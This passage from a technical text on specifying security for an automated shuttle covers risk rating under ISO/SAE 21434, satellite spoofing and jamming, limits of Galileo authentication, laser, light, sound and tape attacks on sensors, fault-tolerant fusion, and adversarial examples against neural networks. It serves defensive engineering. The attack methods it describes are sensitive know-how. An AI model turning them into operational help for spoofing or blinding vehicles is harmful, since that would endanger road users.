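Of these methods, only an attack tree with costs helps much in deciding which threats to deal with first. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, sets out a threat analysis and risk assessment that also helps with this decision. The standard leaves the choice of technique open, so an analyst can use STRIDE to find threats and attack trees to find ways of carrying them out. UN Regulation No. 155 lists threats that a manufacturer must consider.

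For false satellite signals, the analysis of the shuttle could go as follows. All the ratings are illustrative.

1. The **asset**, the thing worth protecting, is the computed position. The property that matters is its integrity.
2. The **damage scenario**, the harm to road users, is that the shuttle leaves its lane and hits an oncoming car.
3. The **threat scenario**, the cause of the harm, is that false satellite signals corrupt the computed position.
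4. The **attack path** is the sequence of actions. The attacker studies the positioning software, gets a transmitter, waits beside the route until the software is uncertain of its position, and transmits until the shuttle crosses the line.
5. The **impact rating** covers safety, financial, operational and privacy harm, each on a scale of negligible, moderate, major and severe. A head-on collision is severe for safety.

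The next step is the **feasibility rating**. One of the standard's example approaches assigns points for what an attack requires, so a higher total means a less feasible attack. The table uses the example values that Breier and Hou reproduce, and rates the attack both for the first person to develop it and for someone who later copies a published method.

| Factor | Levels and points | First attacker | Imitator |
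|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 | 4 | 4 |
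| Total and rating | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | 28, very low | 9, high |

The first attacker is rated an expert, in line with *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (2026), which treats correct satellite spoofing as requiring an understanding of the mathematics and signal theory. The window of opportunity is rated easy because the route is a public road.

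The **risk value**, from 1 to 5, combines impact and feasibility. For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives 2, 3, 4 or 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high. The first attacker therefore poses a risk of 2 and the imitator a risk of 5.

The **treatment** options are to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. The operator could avoid it by not running the shuttle on roads with oncoming traffic, or share it with an insurer. If the operator retains it, the standard calls for a written justification, known as a cybersecurity claim. Reducing the risk is the obvious choice here because it is rated 5.

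The resulting **cybersecurity goal** is that the shuttle shall stay in its lane when somebody sends false satellite signals. A **cybersecurity requirement** specifies what particular parts of the shuttle must do to meet that goal, for instance that the positioning software drops a false source within the clause's time limit. In Jackson's terms, the goal is a requirement and the standard's "requirement" is part of the specification. Separate analyses of the lidar and the wheel sensors would lead to much the same goal, so the engineers can cover all three sources in one clause.

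### How far to trust the numbers

The choice between the two attackers matters most in this example because it can change the order of work, as jamming the satellite signal shows. The rail analysis cites research in which a few watts were enough to jam reception over tens of kilometres, without specialised equipment or knowledge. For the shuttle, jamming might total 1 point, for the easy window. If the shuttle then stops safely and passengers are only delayed, the impact is moderate and the risk is 3. Jamming therefore comes before spoofing if the analyst assumes the first attacker, but after it if the analyst assumes an imitator.

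Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in attacks on vehicle hardware. They rated an attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to disturb a security check when a control unit starts up. Its total score was 27 for the first attacker and 11, 15 or 21 for imitators, depending on their access to the vehicle, so the same attack received all four feasibility ratings. Another of the standard's approaches is based only on how remotely the attacker can act. It gives every attack that needs physical access a very low feasibility rating, regardless of how good the protection is.

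Because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, Breier and Hou recommend rating an imitator unless there is evidence that each attack needs fresh research. They wrote this rule for hardware, but it also makes sense for the shuttle, since the roadside attacker has unlimited time to prepare.

The points also vary between publications. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) lists 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, while the standard's example gives 17. With 10 points, the first attacker's total falls to 21, the feasibility rises to low and the risk becomes 3.

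It is reasonable to use a risk value to decide which clauses to write and fund first. The value shouldn't be used to justify specifying a weaker attacker in a clause, because someone who already has a working transmitter no longer needs six months to develop one.

### Combining STRIDE with an attack catalogue

Marques and colleagues try to make the ratings less dependent on judgement by taking them from CAPEC, the MITRE Corporation's catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. They put the catalogue into a database, linked each pattern to STRIDE categories, and calculated risk from the entries for likelihood, required skill and severity. They tested this on two Bluetooth attacks against a car's headlamps, taken from examples in the standard.

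In the first attack, a false signal switches the headlamps off at night. The new method gives this a risk of 3, and the standard's example gives it 4. In the second attack, a flood of messages leaves the headlamps stuck on low beam, and both give a risk of 2. Marques and colleagues regard the match as a sign of consistency and suggest that their lower figure for the first attack may be more realistic.

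The results don't support much confidence in either conclusion. The method scores likelihood and required skill at 1, 3 or 5 for low, medium or high, and adds them to get feasibility. An attack that needs more skill therefore counts as more feasible, when it should count as less. Reversing the skill scale raises the flooding attack's feasibility score from 4 (3 + 1) to 8 (3 + 5) and its risk to 3, and the results no longer match the standard.

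Impact is a more likely reason for the difference in the first attack than the feasibility calculation that Marques and colleagues cite, since both analyses place feasibility near the middle of the scale. A night-time collision has the highest impact rating, severe, in the standard's example, whereas the Bluetooth pattern has the second-highest in CAPEC, because the catalogue's ratings are estimates for a typical system and it contains no information about headlamps. Analysts can still use a catalogue to find attacks they would have missed, but they have to work out the harm for their own system.

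### Comparing methods and analysts

Few experiments compare the methods directly. In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, Kárpáti, Redda and colleagues (2014) asked practitioners to use both methods at their own workplaces. Attack trees tended to help them find more threats, as in two earlier experiments with students, while misuse cases drew more attention to threats from earlier stages of development. This is a good reason to use both, although a longer list of threats isn't necessarily better. Evidence from real projects is hard to get because organisations are reluctant to publish threat models that attackers or competitors could read, as Czekster (2025) points out in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*.

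Agreement between analysts varies widely. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 experts ranked a set of attacks. Their rankings of one attack varied so much that a single expert might have put it in any of the ten possible positions. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. Two people choosing evenly at random from four levels would be that close 62.5% of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. A one-level difference also changes the shuttle's risk value whenever the impact is severe.

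*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets software agents make payments, reported much higher agreement. Eight people rated 25 threats, and pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time. They had detailed scoring rules and two practice examples, and the questionnaire told them which version of the system to assume for each threat. The shuttle's analysts could probably improve their agreement in the same way, by writing down the attacker and the attack path before anyone assigns points. Agreement doesn't make a rating correct, since raters would also agree on a risk of 2 if they all pictured the first attacker.

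### Whether requirements can be separated from design

Türpe (2017) argues in *The trouble with security requirements* that security needs result from threats, goals and design together, and that a statement about only one of them is incomplete. Threats determine which goals matter, and design choices create new threats. Analysts therefore have to revisit all three repeatedly and cannot simply find the threats, write the requirements and then design the system. He adds that each technique covers only some of these connections. STRIDE, for example, connects design with threats, while the method of Haley and colleagues connects goals with design.

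*Sustainable Adaptive Security* (Pasquale, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a smart home where devices on the home network can open the front door lock. The design assumes that trusted devices don't let strangers in. The tenant then buys a smart speaker and allows it to control the lock. Some speakers obey ultrasonic commands that people can't hear, so the new speaker may give a stranger a way in. The researchers had described the home's requirements and assumptions in a form that a program could check. When they removed the assumption about trusted devices, the program found a sequence of events in which a trusted device lets a stranger in.

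Haley and colleagues accept part of the objection. Their method adds design detail to determine requirements, and they expect analysts to repeat it. For example, if designers decide to identify staff by scanning their eyes, the stored scans become a new asset to protect. But Haley and colleagues argue that they are describing the software's surroundings in more detail, not designing the software itself.

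Both positions are partly right about the shuttle. The requirement that no part of it leaves its lane would still apply after almost any redesign. The attacker bound of one position source out of three is more likely to change, because it depends on how many sources there are and whether one attack can affect several of them. The engineers should repeat the threat analysis when the design changes and expect to revise the bound and the time limits more often than the lane requirement.

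### The social side of security

Abeywickrama and colleagues object that technical clauses leave out the social side of security. In their view, people can be assured that a system is secure only if they trust it, and public trust depends on the media, emotions, politics and competing interests. A specification should therefore also cover people's beliefs and fears about the system, including mistaken ones. They ask, for example, how far pedestrians are passive users of automated vehicles. In disaster relief, where many agencies share data, they want a specification to consider encryption and trust between the agencies together.

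One reply is that public trust in a system may not match its security. Passengers may trust a shuttle that anyone with a transmitter can steer, or distrust one that has passed every trial, so a tester can't learn whether the public trusts a shuttle by attacking it. Abeywickrama and colleagues themselves say that the beliefs behind a social specification are difficult to unify.

Even so, the objection exposes a gap in the shuttle's domain assumptions. The clause requires the shuttle to stop in its lane after an attack, and the engineers assumed passengers would then stay on board. Passengers who don't know why the shuttle has stopped may force the doors and walk into traffic, and an attacker could exploit this. The engineers can add a clause requiring the shuttle to explain the stop and connect passengers to the control centre within 10 seconds, and test it with volunteers.

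Other social questions are harder to write as requirements. In the air traffic project, the stakeholders decided that threats from making aircraft positions public, including attacks in the air, were outside the project's scope. The shuttle's engineers face a similar choice about the pedestrians its cameras film all day. A threat analysis can include a leak of those recordings as a damage scenario, but only if somebody involved recognizes that the system could harm the pedestrians.

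## False and jammed sensor signals

The shuttle's clause assumes that an attacker can falsify one position source out of three. To judge whether that limit is realistic, the engineers need to know what someone beside the road can do to each sensor. These attacks falsify the physical signal before it reaches the sensor. The engineers also need to know whether software can work out the true position from the remaining sources, and how quickly.

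### Satellite spoofing and jamming

A satellite receiver works out its position from arrival times. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time, and the receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's own clock is never exactly right, so every measured distance contains the same error. Apart from smaller corrections,

ρ = r + b

where ρ is the measured distance to a satellite, r is the true distance and b is the clock error expressed as a distance. The receiver's three coordinates and b make four unknowns, so it needs at least four satellites. If every signal arrives late by the same amount, only b changes. If one signal arrives later than it should and the others don't, the position moves. Light travels 0.3 m in a nanosecond, so a few nanoseconds can be enough to put the shuttle over the line.

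The codes and message formats of civil satellite navigation signals are public, so an attacker can transmit imitations. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test at White Sands Missile Range on an unmodified drone of the kind that police forces use. The drone was hovering automatically at about 18 m when false signals from a hilltop about 620 m away took over its receiver. The signals indicated that it was rising, so the autopilot flew it downwards, while a safety pilot stood by to prevent a crash.

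The drone's software took its height directly from an altimeter and ignored the height in the satellite data. However, it used the satellite receiver's vertical speed to predict the next height, which was enough for the attack to work. An engineer who knew only that height came from the altimeter would have concluded that satellite spoofing couldn't affect the drone's height estimate. The shuttle's engineers should therefore trace every use of the satellite data, including speed and time.

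Shepard and colleagues found it much easier to make a drone crash than to steer it precisely, because steering requires the attacker to know the drone's true position to within metres throughout. An attacker can track a shuttle on a fixed route more easily, since anyone on the pavement can see where it is. The team returned to the problem with Andrew Kerns in a journal article, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014).

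*Drone Hack* also proposes requiring civil drones above 18 pounds to have a navigation system that, in each of four fixed attack scenarios, either continues unaffected or detects the attack. This requirement is testable, but a manufacturer could design for only those four scenarios. The drone in the test weighed about 10 pounds, so the rule would not have applied to it.

Jamming is easier than spoofing and can also make spoofing more effective, because a receiver that has lost the genuine signals has to search for new ones and may find the false ones. Shepard and colleagues report that when Iran captured an American drone in 2011, some experts thought that jamming the encrypted military signals might have made the drone fall back on civil ones. They consider Iran's own account highly questionable. Whether or not this happened, a system that loses a protected source shouldn't switch to an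 unprotected one without treating the loss as a possible attack.

Both kinds of interference are now common near conflict zones. The European Commission (2025) reports that a growing number of users, including some in civil aviation, experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it.

### Galileo's message authentication

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, now lets receivers check that its messages are genuine through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). A satellite sends each message with a short tag, computed from the message and a secret key, and broadcasts the key only later. The receiver stores the message and tag, waits for the key, then uses it to recompute the tag and compares the two. An attacker would need the key before its release to forge a message in time.

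The receiver also has to check the key. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, the keys form a chain in which

Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁)

A hash function is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so anyone can confirm that a new key leads back to an earlier one without being able to work out the next key. A digital signature protects the key at the start of the chain.

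Once a key is released, anyone can use it to make valid tags for old messages, so the receiver must know the time accurately enough to reject those messages. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* gives a time tolerance of 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the mode.

The service became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a smart tachograph (a device that records driving) with OSNMA. The Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) states that the service reduces the impact of spoofing but does not prevent it, and does not protect against jamming.

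Galileo's message authentication cannot prevent all spoofing because it authenticates only the content of a message, while a receiver also uses the message's arrival time to calculate its position. An attacker can receive genuine signals and retransmit them with small delays, leaving their authentication tags valid. A delay of 3 nanoseconds changes a measured distance by almost a metre, but the clock check cannot detect such a small delay because it tolerates differences of up to 30 seconds. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) state that a position computed from authenticated messages "cannot be considered authenticated".

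Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues moved a receiver's computed position by almost 4,000 km without altering any message (*Cryptography Is Not Enough*, 2022). Their equipment added less than 24 milliseconds of delay. The receivers they tested didn't check signatures, so the experiment didn't show how a receiver using OSNMA would behave.

In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy describe testing an OSNMA receiver at a live jamming and spoofing trial in Norway in September 2023. The receiver raised an alarm whenever someone forged the message data. In another attack, a jammer first made the receiver lose all signals in the band, and a transmitter then rebroadcast genuine ones. The receiver mostly followed the rebroadcast signals and reported their messages as authentic, but the position it calculated was false.

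The clock check establishes only that two times agree, so an attacker who can also change the receiver's own clock, for example through an unprotected internet time service, can make old signals appear current. Wang and colleagues deceived two commercial receivers and two software receivers this way without breaking any cryptography. An engineer who relies on OSNMA therefore needs a further clause protecting the clock.

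Galileo is also preparing a Signal Authentication Service, which will authenticate the ranging code that receivers use to measure distance. Satellites transmit short, unpredictable stretches of code, which a receiver records and can check only after the key is released. *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that only two satellites transmit the service's signals, and at most one is visible at a time. A receiver at a known location can use one satellite to get the time, but a vehicle needs four to get its position.

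The new service would be slow for a vehicle even with a full set of satellites. Galan-Figueras and colleagues give a delay of at least 10 seconds before a receiver can authenticate a measurement, and 30 seconds between authentications. At full speed the shuttle travels 250 m in 30 seconds.

OSNMA is still worth having, because it defeats attackers who can only forge messages. But a clause shouldn't require fresh authentication at every moment. On a five-hour drive around Calgary, Pirsiavash and colleagues found that OSNMA was available more than 99% of the time under open sky but less than 79% of the time among tall buildings downtown. A receiver can use a verified message for hours, so the shuttle can drive through these gaps. For the attacker bound, the engineers should count the satellite position as falsifiable, with or without OSNMA.

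### Sound against motion sensors

The engineers might think of adding an accelerometer, a cheap chip that measures changes in speed. Inside the chip is a tiny mass on springs, which shifts when the vehicle accelerates. Sound can also move the mass. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, model the measured acceleration as

ŝ(t) = s(t) + A₁A₀ cos(2πFt + φ)

where s(t) is the true acceleration, A₀, F and φ are the loudness, frequency and phase of the sound, and A₁ is the share of it that affects the mass. A₁ is largest when the sound matches the natural frequency of the mass and springs.

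Two design flaws keep the false part of the signal from averaging out, even though it swings equally in both directions. Some chips sample the signal at regular intervals without first filtering out the vibration, so the samples can show a slow movement that isn't there, just as a spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. In other chips, a strong vibration overloads the amplifier, which cuts off one side of the swing more than the other and leaves a steady false acceleration.

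Trippel and colleagues used sound to attack 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They made 15 models report false fluctuating movement and 13 report false steady movement. They also used a $5 speaker to add steps to a Fitbit's count at 3,000 an hour, and steered a toy car by playing a doctored music file on the phone that controlled it. Taking samples at random intervals reduced the false fluctuation on existing chips. Preventing the false steady movement requires a better amplifier, which a buyer has to ask for before choosing the chip. After the US agency CISA issued the alert *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)*, one manufacturer replied that successive generations of its sensors had become less sensitive to vibration.

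### Lasers, radio and light

A lidar sends out laser pulses and computes distances from the time the echoes take to return. An attacker with a laser can send false echoes that make nonexistent obstacles appear or hide real ones. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that sends strong false echoes that seem to come from very close to the lidar. The sensor normally keeps only the strongest echo in each direction, so it drops the genuine one, then discards the false one as too near. The attack relied on the lidar's constant rotation speed and firing pattern, which manufacturers often publish.

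Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes tests on older and newer lidars. The newer ones had different weaknesses, but rapid laser pulses could still hide objects from them without matching their timing. A clause requiring random pulse timing would therefore stop some attacks but still let an attacker hide obstacles. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that ordinary mirrors beside the road can also mislead a lidar, so an attacker may not need a laser.

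Radar also measures echoes, using radio waves, and an attacker can drown them out or imitate them. There is less published evidence of attacks on radar than on lidar. *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023) cites experiments on a Tesla Model S in which Yan and colleagues jammed and spoofed the radar and the ultrasonic parking sensors, and blinded the cameras.

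The simplest attack on a camera is a bright light. According to *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a laser pointed directly at a camera blinded it for about 3 seconds, and bursts of light can disrupt its exposure control for 1 to 6 seconds. One attack with ordinary lights worked only from 50 to 200 cm away. The shuttle travels 25 m in 3 seconds, more than twice the distance it needs for a firm stop, so it has to start braking before the image returns. Altering the scene, for example with a sticker on a sign, raises different problems because the camera still works correctly.

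*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, traces how sensor errors spread through a vehicle. For instance, strong light may distort the camera's estimate of distance, which may make the vehicle brake or drift. The outcome depends partly on which sensor the software gives the most weight. Engineers therefore can't assume that each attack has only one consequence, and they have to test for false braking as well as failure to brake.

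An attacker who can touch the vehicle may need very little equipment. In August 2026, Calipari and colleagues from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, in which the attacker puts a particular kind of tape over the lidar or the camera, as Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes how scratches on a camera lens can have a similar effect, changing how far away objects appear. It notes that the scratches stay on the vehicle, so the defender has to inspect the lens instead of looking for something odd in the scene.

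*Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) describes an attack that uses suction cups to mount an extra lens in front of a car's camera. It notes that a driver is more likely to notice the lens on the front camera than on a side camera. The shuttle has no driver who could notice a lens in either position.

These attacks show that the table describing the roadside attacker is wrong to list only radio transmitters as equipment. The table rules out getting inside the shuttle's casing but not touching the outside, which a passenger can do at every stop, so only the equipment row excludes tape. The engineers should expand that row to include lasers, lamps, mirrors and anything that sticks to the shuttle. They can leave out loudspeakers as long as no accelerometer contributes to the computed position.

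### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Suppose that each of p sensors determines the position by itself, and that an attacker falsifies s of them. The p − s genuine sensors report the same place. The false ones can agree on another place, but they have only s votes. The genuine sensors win if

p − s > s, or p > 2s

A system with three sensors can therefore tolerate one false sensor, and it needs five to tolerate two. If half the sensors are false (p = 2s), they can all report one place while the others report another, and the readings don't show which half is genuine.

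Real sensors never agree exactly, so the software needs a rule that allows for ordinary error. A simple rule is to take the median of the reported sideways positions. With three sources and one false, this middle value is either genuine or falls between two genuine values. If each genuine source is accurate to 0.1 m, so is the result, however wrong the false one is. An average would be much worse, because a single source that is wrong by 3 m shifts the average of three by 1 m.

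Many sensors can't determine the position on their own. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) works out how many false sensors a system can tolerate when its software combines readings over time. The general condition for tolerating s false sensors, which Shoukry and Tabuada call 2s-sparse observability, is that the remaining sensors still determine the system's state after any 2s sensors are removed.

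The condition removes 2s sensors instead of s because the same readings could otherwise fit two different positions, x if one set of s sensors is false and x′ if another set of s is false. Together the two sets contain at most 2s sensors, and all the other sensors are genuine in both cases, so they fit both positions. If the condition holds, those other sensors are enough to determine the position, so only one position fits the readings. Where each sensor determines the position alone, the condition requires only that one sensor remain, which is p > 2s again.

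Detecting an attack is easier than correcting it. *Linear system security* (2017) defines a security index δ, the smallest number of sensors that an attacker must falsify to escape detection. Without noise, software can detect an attack on fewer than δ sensors and correct one on fewer than δ/2. In the paper's example, a system with seven sensors has an index of 5, so its software can detect up to four false sensors but correct only up to two.

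The shuttle is less protected than its three sources suggest, because its wheel sensors measure how far it has moved and turned but not where it started. Without the satellite receiver and the lidar, the wheel sensors can't determine the position, so the condition fails for s = 1, and the index is 2. If the satellite position is 0.8 m to the left of the lidar position from the start of the journey, the software can detect that one of them is false but can't identify which, because the wheel readings fit both. The positioning software in Baidu Apollo had the same weakness, because the motion sensors used alongside its satellite receiver and lidar measured only movement.

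The engineers can fix this by burying magnets in the road that give the shuttle its exact position as it passes. If the sideways position computed from the wheels drifts by 2 mm for every metre travelled, a magnet every 50 m keeps the error to at most 0.1 m, and the wheels count as a third full source. K, the list of domain assumptions, must then include the assumption that the magnets stay where the engineers put them. An attacker would have to dig up the road to make this assumption false, which is much more conspicuous than using a transmitter.

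Attackers may also switch from one sensor to another. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) proves that, for its method, switching doesn't reduce the number of false sensors the software can correct. The shuttle's wheel sensors need more care because a false reading affects the computed position until the shuttle reaches the next magnet. The engineers should count the wheel sensors as false until then.

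All these results assume that each attack can falsify only one sensor, but sources that look separate may share a weakness. Software that matches lidar measurements to a map often starts its search near the satellite position, so a false satellite signal can make both position estimates wrong. A piece of tape on a window can block both a camera and a lidar behind it. The engineers need to show that the shuttle's three sources have no such common weakness, and adding a sensor doesn't help if it shares a weakness with the existing ones.

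Even without a common weakness, an attacker could use both a transmitter and a laser, and tolerating both would take five independent sources. The combined attack is harder than either alone because the attacker must keep the laser aimed at a moving lidar and match the two false positions to within centimetres. An operator might therefore reasonably keep the bound at one source and record the combined attack as a residual risk.

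### Slow drift

Software often rejects any reading too far from the position it expects. Suppose the limit is 0.2 m and the receiver gives ten readings a second. An attacker who moves the false position by 1 cm with each reading stays well within the limit. The software accepts each reading and shifts its expected position by up to 1 cm, so the next false reading also looks normal. After eight seconds the position can be wrong by 0.8 m. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) notes that recent spoofing research uses slow changes of this kind to get past receivers that compare satellite data with motion sensor data.

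The wheels provide only weak evidence of sideways drift. At full speed, a drift of 0.1 metres per second corresponds to a change in direction of only about 0.7 degrees, and a slightly soft tyre might cause a similar error. In the attack that Shen and colleagues studied, the drift didn't stay slow, and a limit on each reading would not have been enough. The software also needs the limit on sideways drift that the earlier clause assumed, and it should never reject two sources because a third disagrees with them.

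Without the magnets, the shuttle has to stop when its sources disagree, since it can't tell which to follow. It may still be following the false one while it brakes. At the drift speed of 0.1 metres per second that the software allows, the margin of 0.5 m on each side lasts

0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 s

Stopping from 8.3 metres per second at a firm 3 metres per second squared takes

8.3 ÷ 3 = 2.8 s

which leaves 2.2 seconds to detect the attack. The Signal Authentication Service, with its delay of at least 10 seconds, couldn't meet this deadline. A comparison of two sources might just do so. In 2.2 seconds the false source moves 0.22 m, and two genuine sources that are each accurate to 0.1 m can differ by 0.2 m.

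This is the best case, because it assumes the shuttle starts exactly in the middle of the lane and knows its position perfectly. In practice, steering and ordinary error reduce the margin to 0.2 m, which lasts only 2 seconds, so the shuttle would leave its lane even if it braked immediately.

The magnets solve the problem while all three sources work, because the middle value stays accurate to 0.1 m even if the software doesn't detect a false source. They don't help when trees block the satellite signals or a jammer drowns them out. Only two sources then remain, one of which may be false, and an attacker can wait for such a moment. The engineers can gain time by lowering the limit on sideways drift from 0.1 to 0.035 metres per second. The drift then takes at least 5.7 seconds to reach 0.2 m, which leaves 2.9 seconds before the shuttle must brake. In that time the shuttle travels 24 m, enough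 for a vehicle 5 m long to clear a junction 15 m wide.

The lower limit makes the software slower to correct genuine errors, and an error of 0.1 m now takes about 3 seconds. Braking at 3 metres per second squared is twice as hard as the earlier clause assumed, so passengers should be seated. Anybody with a jammer can still stop the shuttle, but they can't make it stop in the middle of a junction.

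With the shorter braking distance of 11.6 m, driving through a junction and stopping beyond it takes 31.6 m instead of 43 m. The clause now allows 35 m, which takes 5.6 seconds and so fits within the 5.7. Like the others, these figures are illustrative. The revised clause, which replaces the earlier one on false positions, reads:

> No part of the shuttle shall leave its lane when the roadside attacker falsifies, jams or covers any one of the three position sources, suddenly or gradually, even if another source is missing. This applies in all conditions in which the shuttle carries passengers. Whenever a source is missing or any two sources differ by more than 0.2 m, the shuttle shall stop within 35 m, in its lane and outside any junction, unless all three sources agree again before it stops. To show that the shuttle meets these requirements, the manufacturer shall complete 300 track trials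 without a failure for each kind of equipment available to the attacker. Testers who know the design shall choose the drift speeds and repeated interruptions used in the trials. The manufacturer shall also provide a written argument that no single attack can falsify two sources.

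## Attacks on learned perception and on training data

An attacker can change the scene in front of the shuttle's sensors without tampering with the sensors themselves. If somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign, the camera still captures the sign and sticker accurately, so any mistake happens in the software that interprets the image.

That software is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the network gives the right answer for most of a large set of labelled images. The network learns whatever patterns separate the labels, which may not be the features people look for, such as a stop sign's eight sides and the word STOP. An attacker can therefore search for a change that greatly affects the network's output but barely affects how people interpret what they see.

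*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines common terms for these attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples from which a model learns. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake.

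### The robustness property

Most research on evasion uses one property. A classifier F is robust at an image x, up to a distance ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images. Researchers usually measure it either as the largest change to any one pixel or as the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A value of ε means little until the engineer says which measure it uses.

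Take a toy classifier for grey images of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above 0. Suppose that the total for one image is 0.8. An attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by δ and brightens all the others by δ. The total falls by

10,000 × 0.01 × δ = 100δ

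and the classifier stops reporting the sign once δ reaches 0.008. On the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, this is about two levels, which nobody would notice. Each change is tiny, but the attacker makes 10,000 of them and they all push the total the same way. The Euclidean distance between the two images is √(10,000 × 0.008²) = 0.8.

To certify the property, an engineer has to prove that no change within ε alters the answer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast the score f(x) can change. Moving the image by a distance d changes the score by at most K × d, so the answer cannot change within a radius of |f(x)| / K. In the toy classifier K is 1, so the radius is 0.8, which matches the attack exactly. For a network with many layers, the engineer can multiply the layers' constants, but the product may greatly overestimate K and give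 a radius too small to be useful. Hu and colleagues avoid this by giving every layer a constant of 1.

Verification tools work on trained networks. A typical tool starts with the range of allowed inputs and computes the range of possible values after each layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other sign, the tool has proved that the network classifies every allowed input as a stop sign. If the ranges are too wide to tell, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again until it finds a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

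Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's design. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, lets the network classify them all and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many votes. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the certified radius as

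r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of the normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 99% and 1%, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16. Stronger noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

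### What certification can reach

Verification tools still struggle with large networks. The traffic-sign problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) use three networks of about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, images of 30 to 64 pixels a side, and changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels to each pixel. The tools have up to 480 seconds for each question about a single image. The competition's vision transformers, a more complex type of network, have only about 70,000 parameters and are tested with changes of one level in 255. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it allow changes to only one pixel.

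Smoothing works on much larger networks, but it needs many noisy copies of each image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the number at tens or hundreds of thousands. A shuttle that certified ten images a second with 100,000 copies each would have to run its network a million times a second. The guarantee covers only the classifier that votes across the copies, so the shuttle would lose it by running the network once per image to save time.

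Hu and colleagues have scaled up the Lipschitz method to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their best network for a Euclidean ε of 36/255 (about 0.14) classifies 57.0% of images correctly and has a certificate for 41.2%. For an ε of 1, the figures are 41.0% and 22.4%. Recognising a few dozen types of sign is easier, so a sign classifier would probably do better. But an ε of 1 is very small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values, and if the attacker spreads the change evenly over them, each may change by

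1 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0026

or about two thirds of one brightness level.

### Stickers, posters and clothing

Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on the sign in the toy example. The sticker covers 400 of the 10,000 pixels and changes each by 0.5 in the harmful direction. The total falls by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2, which is more than enough to hide the sign. The Euclidean distance is √(400 × 0.5²) = 10, over 12 times the certified radius, so the certificate is still correct but does not cover this attack.

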